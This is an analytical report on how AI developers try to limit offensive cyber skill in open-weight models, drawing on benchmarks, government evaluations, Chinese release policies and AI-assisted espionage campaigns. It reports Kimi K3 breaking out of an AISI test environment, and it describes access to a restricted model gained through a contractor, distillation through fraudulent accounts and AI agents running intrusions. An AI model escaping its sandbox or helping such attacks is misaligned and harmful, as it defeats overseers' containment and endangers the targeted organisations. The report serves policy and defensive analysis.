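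## Removing offensive skill from a model's weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as The Indian Express explains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber skill of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

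A developer can still control access before it publishes the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard that Z.ai also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before the release. This gave them time to fix the flaws Z.ai knew about, but not those that users would later find with the model.

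A model's size also limits who can run it. The Chinese technology site ITHome calculates that the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Hardly anyone could run that on a home computer, but a state service or a well-funded criminal gang could buy or rent the hardware.

A developer that wants to publish weights and still limit their misuse therefore has to make the model itself worse at attacking.

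### Filtering, practice tasks and unlearning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Many developers then add mid-training on more carefully chosen material. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

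Data filtering removes unwanted material before the model learns from it. A developer labels a sample of text as wanted or unwanted, trains a small classifier on the labels, then runs it over the whole collection and leaves out whatever scores above a threshold. The simplest version drops whole documents, so a long and useful article about programming can be lost because of one paragraph about exploits.

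Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. One way to do this is to let the model read the whole document but ignore the unwanted tokens when calculating its error:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave the correct token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting unwanted text.

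Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens reduced the models' medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest models, learning about medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power. The researchers could still train filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions. Filtering also worked when some labels were wrong, if the model had enough pretraining.

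*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that those largest models had at most 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 1,500 times as many. If the trend continued, filtering would work very well on a model of that size, but experiments on small models and a different subject don't show that it would continue.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out knowledge closer to a real threat, removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a request.

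A developer can apply the equivalent of data filtering to reinforcement learning by dropping practice tasks that reward a model for exploiting programs and keeping those that reward it for building or repairing them. The model then gets less direct practice at attacking, though it may pick up related skills from the remaining tasks.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. A common method, gradient ascent, changes the model's parameters to increase its errors on the unwanted text, where ordinary training would reduce them. Developers find this attractive because they don't have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage for many models.

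Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved gradient ascent into pretraining, alternating it with ordinary training on filtered text. They also targeted medical knowledge, in models the largest of which had at least a billion parameters. Later training can restore some of what any of these methods removes. Glarou and Jaggi found that it restored the knowledge quickly after unlearning, more slowly after filtering, and most slowly when they had also suppressed the knowledge during pretraining.

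### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and offered it immediately as a hosted model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work at once. The company reported improvements in all of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, the model scored 65.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

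Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and ITHome reports that it did so on 5 November. Between announcing K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, Moonshot could still have monitored how people used the model and withdrawn it.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as Moonshot did more post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general programming tasks.

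Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had not gone through this removal. It used an unpublished internal test of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice despite the software's defences.

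The table combines scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Maier, ITHome and Constantin, 2026). The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved on a 21-task test.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
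| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks. A test with 42 tasks could give the same scores, but only if every model happened to solve an even number.

The released model, with the security material removed, failed four of the 21 tasks (19.0 per cent), compared with two (9.5 per cent) for the version that kept it. If the removal had no effect and the six failures fell at random between the two versions, the released model would do at least this much worse about a third of the time. Moonshot's comparison is therefore weak evidence that the removal reduced the model's skill at all, and DeepSeek's lead of one task is even weaker evidence.

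The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be luck. Moonshot's extra training raised the score from 7 tasks to 19, and the removal lowered it by only two, to 17.

### What the coding scores show

An optimistic reading of these results is that filtering reduced offensive skill with little loss of programming ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not perfect.

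The wider set of scores that ITHome published gives this reading some support. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
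| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 | Not given | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 | Not given | 15.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 16 points behind Opus 5.5 on ExploitBench and 14 behind on ExploitGym. Moonshot may have removed some of Kimi's offensive skill, or Opus 5.5 may be better at exploits because it is better at programming. The two models are level on two of the coding tests, which fits Moonshot having removed offensive skill and left programming alone, but Opus 5.5 scored twice as high on Program Bench.

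The table has other limitations. Maier notes that Moonshot ran some of the competing models itself and took other scores from leaderboards and rival companies. The table also has no coding scores for the version of K3.1 Pro without the removal, so readers can't work out how much the removal affected coding performance.

In September, Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI suggested filtering as a way to stop open models from giving powerful cyber tools to bad actors. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), thinks filtering slows the growth of offensive skill but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. He points out that K3.1 Pro improved dramatically on Moonshot's exploit test even though the company had withheld dangerous data. By his account, Moonshot concluded that better coding data had led to better cyber skills.

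OpenAI's experience with specialised training fits Colville's view. GPT-6 Cyber scored only about 6 points more on ExploitGym than the general model it came from. This suggests that leaving security training out of a strong general model may also make only a modest difference.

However, Moonshot didn't test what general programming ability could do by itself. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. The knowledge kept from K3 can't explain the whole improvement, since K3 solved only about seven tasks, but further training may have taught the model to use it. Testing general programming ability alone would require training a large model from scratch without security material, which would be very expensive.

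The other Chinese models also show that coding scores are an imperfect guide to offensive skill. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 score almost the same on Terminal-Bench, but if Moonshot used 21 exploit tasks, DeepSeek's model solved 18 and GLM-5.3 solved 12. DeepSeek's model also did about as well as K3.1 Pro on exploits despite scoring 23 points lower on Terminal-Bench. A developer's training choices therefore still seem to matter. But Colville's reading fits the results of Moonshot's late and partial removal better than the hopeful reading does.

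### Why security is harder to filter than biology

A developer can often recognise dangerous biological data by the organism it came from. The makers of Evo 2, a biological model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the open version of their protein model. These filters make the models less useful to vaccine researchers, who study the same viruses, but a model can still learn much about yeast or wheat without the viral data.

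Most software flaws are unlabeled mistakes in ordinary code, and a model can learn about them from the bug reports, code reviews and patches that programmers write every day. A patch shows the faulty lines next to the corrected ones. If the model's developer removes these records from the training data to keep the model from learning what flaws look like, the model also gets worse at repairing software.

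Training courses pose the same problem. If a developer filtered Kovah and Udonsi's class out of the training data because bug hunters learn from it, the model would also lose a good lesson in writing safe code.

Exploit writing also depends less on remembering facts than misusing biology does, which may require particular details that a filtered model has never read. Someone attacking an open-source program can give the model the program's source code, as Moonshot did in its test, and the model can work out much of what it needs from that. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use information supplied in a request, and this is a bigger problem for hacking because much of the relevant information is in the code itself.

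Practice at ordinary programming also helps a model write exploits. An agent that learns to fix bugs has to run a program, make it fail, study the failure, change something and try again. An exploit writer does much of the same work until the program fails, then tries to control the failure instead of preventing it.

Some offensive skills should be easier to separate from programming. Programmers rarely need to know how to get past an operating system's defences against exploits or hide inside a company's network, so a developer could probably filter out material on those subjects with less damage to the model's programming ability. But the software in Moonshot's test had its defences switched on, and the released model still solved most of the tasks.

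### What outsiders found

Independent evidence on K3.1 Pro is limited. According to Colville, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it scored higher than any other open-weight model on the company's cyber benchmarks and, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, refused none of the questions on safety grounds. NIST reports that K3's safeguards had likewise not prevented it from attempting exploits or attacks in the British and American government tests.

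Moonshot therefore seems to have relied on reducing skill without adding many refusals. Refusals in an open-weight model are a weak defence against a capable attacker, but they could stop a casual user who doesn't know how to remove them.

The security company Hacktron got a very different result when it tested five models on a single difficult task. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes how Hacktron gave the models a working exploit for flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, and asked them to adapt it to another system. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. GLM-5.3 made partial progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step.

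In Moonshot's test, GLM-5.3 was clearly the weakest of those three open-weight models. One exploit isn't enough to show which ranking is right, and Hacktron may have used the hosted version of K3.1 Pro. But the result suggests that a score of 81 per cent on one company's test overstates how reliably the model can attack unfamiliar systems.

There is better outside evidence that the model's general ability improved. ITHome reports that Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 real user sessions, put K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. Its reliability at running computer commands rose from below the average of the ranked models to well above it.

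### Moonshot's rule for releasing weights

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. According to Maier, the company argues that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released at least three months before it. Moonshot also expects open weights to help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that are rarely reviewed for security.

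This rule is flawed because most frontier models are hosted, so their developers can watch users and close their accounts. Colville reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved organisations, beat K3.1 Pro by just three percentage points on one important cyber benchmark. A criminal whom Anthropic would never approve gains a lot from a download that is nearly as good, even though it doesn't extend the frontier.

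The marginal effect of Moonshot's release also depends on which models the same criminal could already download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already about as good on Moonshot's own test, so the release added little by that measure, but it added something by Artificial Analysis's tests, where K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model. The removal may have mattered more than its size suggests, because without it K3.1 Pro would have scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test.

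Moonshot's rule also loosens whenever proprietary models improve, because it limits an open-weight model's skill only relative to its closed rivals. It sets no level of offensive skill that Moonshot considers too dangerous to publish.

### Tencent's defensive-only training

The Chinese technology company Tencent released its model Hy4 on 4 November, the day before Moonshot published the weights of its own model. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as identifying software flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out. Chinese developers may also have had in mind their government's October proposal to restrict exports of AI tools for cyberattacks.

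Tencent drew the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. This is sensible because programmers need to find flaws and can usually fix them without a finished exploit. But finding flaws is also a large part of an attacker's work, and a skilled attacker could use Hy4 to find a flaw and then write the exploit without its help. Drawing the line there also hinders defenders, who use reverse engineering to study malware and penetration testing to check their own networks.

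Tencent said its security specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks of helping users break into software or bypass its protections. At launch, Tencent had not published the weights or its report on the safety tests, but promised to release both later. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* expected the weights to be available for download within days. Outsiders can't check Tencent's claim until they can test the weights, and unlike Moonshot, Tencent didn't give scores for the same model trained without the filter.

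*Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) reported on 29 August that Tencent had published the weights of an earlier version of Hy4, with 770 billion parameters. Berliner Zeitung gives the same size for the November models. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes training data built around the work of the company's own experts, including security experts. If Tencent didn't apply the same filter to the preview, an attacker who finds the November model too limited can use the August one instead.

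## How restricted capability reaches other users

Outsiders can gain a model's skills even if its developer doesn't release the weights. Someone may use the hosted model without approval or steal the weights. A rival may train its own model on the hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Another developer may also reach the same skills independently.

| Route | What the outsider gets | Main control | Can the developer reverse it? |
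|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved use | Answers from the hosted model | Account security, checks on suppliers, monitoring | Yes, by cutting off access, though the user keeps past answers |
| Stolen weights | The model itself | Security around every copy | No |
| Distillation | A model that imitates some of the original's skill | Detecting linked accounts, limiting requests, refusing dangerous ones | Only in part, because the rival keeps the answers it has |
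| Independent development | A different model of similar skill | None that the first developer holds, though governments can restrict chips | No |

### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said the group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity.

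Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Tech Brew (2026) reports that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* also traces the access to a contractor. The group therefore seems to have bypassed Anthropic's selection of partners without having to deceive anyone at the company about their identity.

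A developer can choose whom to invite, but outsiders may also get in through any contractor that has access. Tech Brew points out that the group got access to Mythos before CISA, the US cyber defence agency. Nobody has reported any harm from the group's use, and Anthropic could cut off their access because it still held the weights.

Attackers also take over accounts that have legitimate access. SiliconANGLE describes a May 2026 case from CrowdStrike's research in which an intruder gained control of a customer's identity on a cloud provider's AI service. The service required a form explaining the intended use before it unlocked the models. The intruder filled it in and then made nearly 200,000 requests. A provider can't use such a form to tell a customer from someone who has taken over the customer's account, which is why OpenAI's hardware keys and approved internet addresses matter.

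Some attackers use hosted models that are open to the public. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the group Slime22 used Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. The security company CyCraft found that a seller of hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. When anyone can open an account, the developer has to rely on refusals and monitoring.

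### Theft and distillation

CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that China-linked groups were stepping up espionage against technology companies to steal AI capabilities they couldn't build fast enough themselves. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* says CrowdStrike named five groups that targeted technology more than any other industry. One of them tried to get into accounts at more than 340 organisations, mostly American.

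This is good evidence that spies want AI companies' secrets, but it doesn't show that any of them has copied a leading closed model. A thief would have to move a very large set of files undetected, then find enough hardware to run the model. But a single successful theft couldn't be undone, and the early leak of Stable Diffusion's weights shows that a developer can lose control of a model well before it plans to release it.

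Distillation can be done through customer accounts, without a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a limit on each account would have done little unless it was strict enough to annoy ordinary customers. The model's developer has to work out which accounts belong together.

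Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate, widely used method and that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It complains that the three companies broke its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. The US government has since made similar accusations. According to eWeek, an April White House memo alleged industrial-scale distillation by foreign organisations based mainly in China.

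A distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer collected. If safeguards block requests for exploits, those answers contain few exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models so badly at writing exploits. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot gave K3 little security training. The jump in skill from K3 to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot credited to its own security training, fits that explanation. Blocking exploit requests doesn't stop a rival from collecting good answers about ordinary programming, and training on those may indirectly improve a model's offensive skill.

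Even a developer that stopped all theft and distillation of its models would have only limited time before others caught up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that the latest models' gains fit long-term trends and were not a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from roughly 60 to 87 per cent in a year. The forecast was largely right, though OpenAI later found that models had seen some of the test's problems in training. If progress is that predictable, other developers can expect to reach the same level through their own development work. Governments can try to slow them by restricting the sale of advanced chips.

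### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skill. It tested an open-weight model, looked for an earlier closed model with similar results, and counted the months between their releases. The tests consisted of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

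| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None as weak, as it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

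AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

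The figure shows how long open-weight models took to match closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The lag could grow to a year without contradicting AISI's July measurement.

Later that month, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3 and compared scores without converting them into months. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

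How far K3 lags behind Mythos Preview depends on the measure. K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. But K3 never reached the final step of ExploitBench, which Mythos Preview had reached, so on that measure it had not caught up.

The assessment also placed models on a common scale, using a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions. If two models have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ and solve a task with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then

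$$\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)} = 10^{(s_A-s_B)/400}$$

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. K3's position on this scale is less certain than the others' because it is based only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. K3's hosting limited which tests the evaluators could run.

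Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Ding and Anderson report that the model also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

A September report from Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed leading closed American ones by just over four months in general ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Moonshot said in October that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models released at least three months earlier. These estimates are fairly close to AISI's, but their agreement is weak evidence about cyber skill because Mozilla measured general ability and Moonshot was justifying its own release.

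### Why the lag on tests isn't a lag in attacks

The British and American evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full skill, which is the right comparison for a government asking what a model can do. But a criminal without approval must choose between an open-weight model that hardly refuses anything and a stronger hosted model that may refuse the request and record it. The open-weight model may already be the better tool for that person.

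Price also matters. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to NDTV, researchers at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 told Bloomberg in August that Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek to more powerful Chinese models because it was cheap and had few safeguards. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3 and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

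TeamT5 also said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. The groups may have grown or received new orders over the same period, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. But a group can benefit from a model that is months behind the best one, especially if its members already know how to attack.

Benchmarks can also make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. Many tests specify which flaw to exploit, so the model doesn't have to search a large program for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the Fable 5 exploit demonstration, for example, but this is weak evidence that it could find an unknown flaw on its own. The same problem arises when someone gives a small model the faulty code and credits it with matching a model that had to find that code. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and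 count their false alarms as well as their discoveries.

### DeepSeek in a campaign across 14 countries

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an operation by Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group. The group used DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, a program that gives AI agents attack tools and divides an intrusion into tasks. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. Targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies.

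CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), citing CyberScoop, gives a figure of about 140, which includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded. The true number could therefore be far higher than nine.

The agents worked much faster than people. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically sent up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike also thinks the agents let one operator attack more targets at once and use a wider range of methods than manual work would allow.

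A human operator still gave instructions in Chinese at important points. The operator also supplied material that the model couldn't have produced, including credentials from a 2022 file. A Greek government body had probably never replaced those credentials. An attacker who can log in with old credentials doesn't need a model that can write a new browser exploit.

In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for a run on The Last Ones. If they used tokens in the same proportions as AISI's tests, this would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.5. CrowdStrike reported the token count without the cost, so this is only a rough illustration, but it helps explain why a patient attacker might prefer a cheaper, weaker model. An attacker with a fixed budget can give the cheaper model many more attempts, whereas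 a test with a fixed token limit gives both models the same number of tokens.

The published accounts do not establish whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for a hosted service. DeepSeek could have closed an account on its own service, but it could not have cut off access to a downloaded copy. The campaign is therefore good evidence that an open-weight model can be useful in real attacks, but not that publishing the weights made this campaign possible.

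The attackers did not depend on DeepSeek either. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, much as cracked copies of Cobalt Strike did. A company that hosts a model can delay an ARTEX user by banning them, but the user can switch to another model.

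ARTEX has also reached people outside state espionage. Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use it since late August. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher, described the Vapor Panda campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

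Kaspersky described a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, run by Chinese-speaking operators using another open-source attack program. They broke in by hand and only later installed software that took orders from an AI agent. They gained control of the main administrator accounts three to four days later. Because the operators needed the skill to break in before they could use the agent, AI seems mainly to have saved skilled people time, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

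### Chinese developers start to hold back weights

For most of 2025 and 2026, Chinese companies supplied the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions largely determine how soon people can download models with restricted skills. In July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for the country to encourage open source (Webster, 2026). By autumn, his government and several companies were becoming more cautious about offensive cyber skills.

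In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that models considered "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5 told them that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. That would give China a reason to keep its best models at home even if it didn't care about foreign victims.

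The proposal was still a draft in November. If the final version treats posting weights on a public website as an export, it will be stricter than American export law, which generally exempts published technology. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it did not cover published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Neither country can use an export rule to recall weights already downloaded abroad, and a Chinese export ban would not stop attackers who work from China.

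Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Qwen is one of the most downloaded families of open-weight models, and its users cannot run the newest version privately or adapt it to their own work. Older Qwen models remain available to anyone who kept a copy.

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that could lead it to do the same. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. According to Inc. Russia, the policy has three levels, which DeepSeek will apply separately in each area.

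| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least as good as the best open-weight models, but below the best closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, with staged release possible |
| L3 | At least as good as the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

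If a model at the highest level fails the test, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or limit particular abilities. The company decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It also plans to switch off the service's safeguards when testing candidates for download. This is sensible, but downloaders can also train a model further, so a thorough test would include some further training.

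The levels share a weakness with Moonshot's rule on the frontier of cyber capability, because each company's release can make the next company's release easier to approve. A model as skilled as Mythos Preview would have been at L3 in April 2026. By December the Astra models had passed Mythos Preview, so an equally skilled model could fall to L2. Once another company published stronger weights, the model would fall to L1 and need only standard checks. Shevlane and Dafoe warned about this pattern among researchers who each treat others' publications as a reason to publish.

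DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Chinese developers have so far given outsiders little to check. Actualno cites an October analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

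DeepSeek's current policy allows it to withhold models in the future, but it has not said that it will withhold any particular one. Alibaba has already withheld weights.

### Commercial interests in open and closed weights

OpenAI and Anthropic lose business when customers can download a cheaper model only a few months behind theirs. In July, Axios reported that both companies were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns were sincere but that commercial considerations were a major factor. He worries that regulation could let the companies form "a safety cartel".

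His concern is reasonable, particularly when a company proposes a rule that would ban its competitors' main product, but it doesn't make the warnings false. AISI, which sells no models, has given a similar warning about open weights. Tom's Hardware reports that people already share versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, so a casual user who couldn't alter a model can download an altered one.

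AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models that a hosted service can't fully match. Users can keep their data private and rely on a version that the developer can't change or withdraw. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company may want a downloadable model for good reasons unrelated to hacking.

Chinese developers have their own financial reasons to close their models. If DeepSeek withholds its strongest weights, business customers will depend more on its paid cloud service. But Inc. Russia points out that customers who must keep data on their own machines could switch to open-weight models from Moonshot and other suppliers, so a developer that withholds its weights for safety reasons may lose those customers to a competitor that releases its weights.

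## What a head start gives defenders, and which defenders get it

AISI estimates that open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the cyber skill of closed ones. A developer that restricts its best model can therefore give approved defenders only a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes early access to Claude Mythos Preview in those terms. The head start reduces harm only if defenders find flaws, programmers fix them and owners install the fixes before attackers get a similar model.

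### A thousand flaws over seven months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that approved defenders find 1,000 flaws at once and programmers fix 20 per cent of the remaining ones each month. After $t$ months, the number without a fix is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.8^t$$

About 410 remain after four months and 210 after seven, so three extra months roughly halve the number left for attackers to find.

A fix protects a computer only after its owner installs it. If an owner installs each fix $d$ months after its release, the computer still has $1{,}000 \times 0.8^{t-d}$ of the flaws after $t$ months.

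| When the owner installs fixes | Flaws left after four months | Flaws left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 410 | 210 |
| One month late | 512 | 262 |
| Three months late | 800 | 410 |
| Never | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An owner who acts three months late is no safer after a seven-month head start than a prompt owner is after a four-month one. A hospital gains nothing from a head start of any length if the maker of its scanner no longer supplies patches.

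Attackers often need only one flaw, so these counts make the benefit look larger than it is. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding any given unfixed flaw. The chance of finding at least one is about 99 per cent when 1,000 flaws remain, 87 per cent when 410 remain and 65 per cent when 210 remain. Fixing nearly four-fifths of the flaws therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by only about a third. Programmers can reduce the risk further by first fixing the flaws that attackers are most likely to find or that would do the most damage.

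The rate also stays at 20 per cent only if programmers fix more flaws when they have more to fix. A team that can fix only 50 flaws a month would still have 650 open after seven months.

### What approved defenders have found

At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The programme's page doesn't include the number that software makers had confirmed or fixed. The claim is therefore evidence that the model could find many flaws, but not that the programme had made anyone safer.

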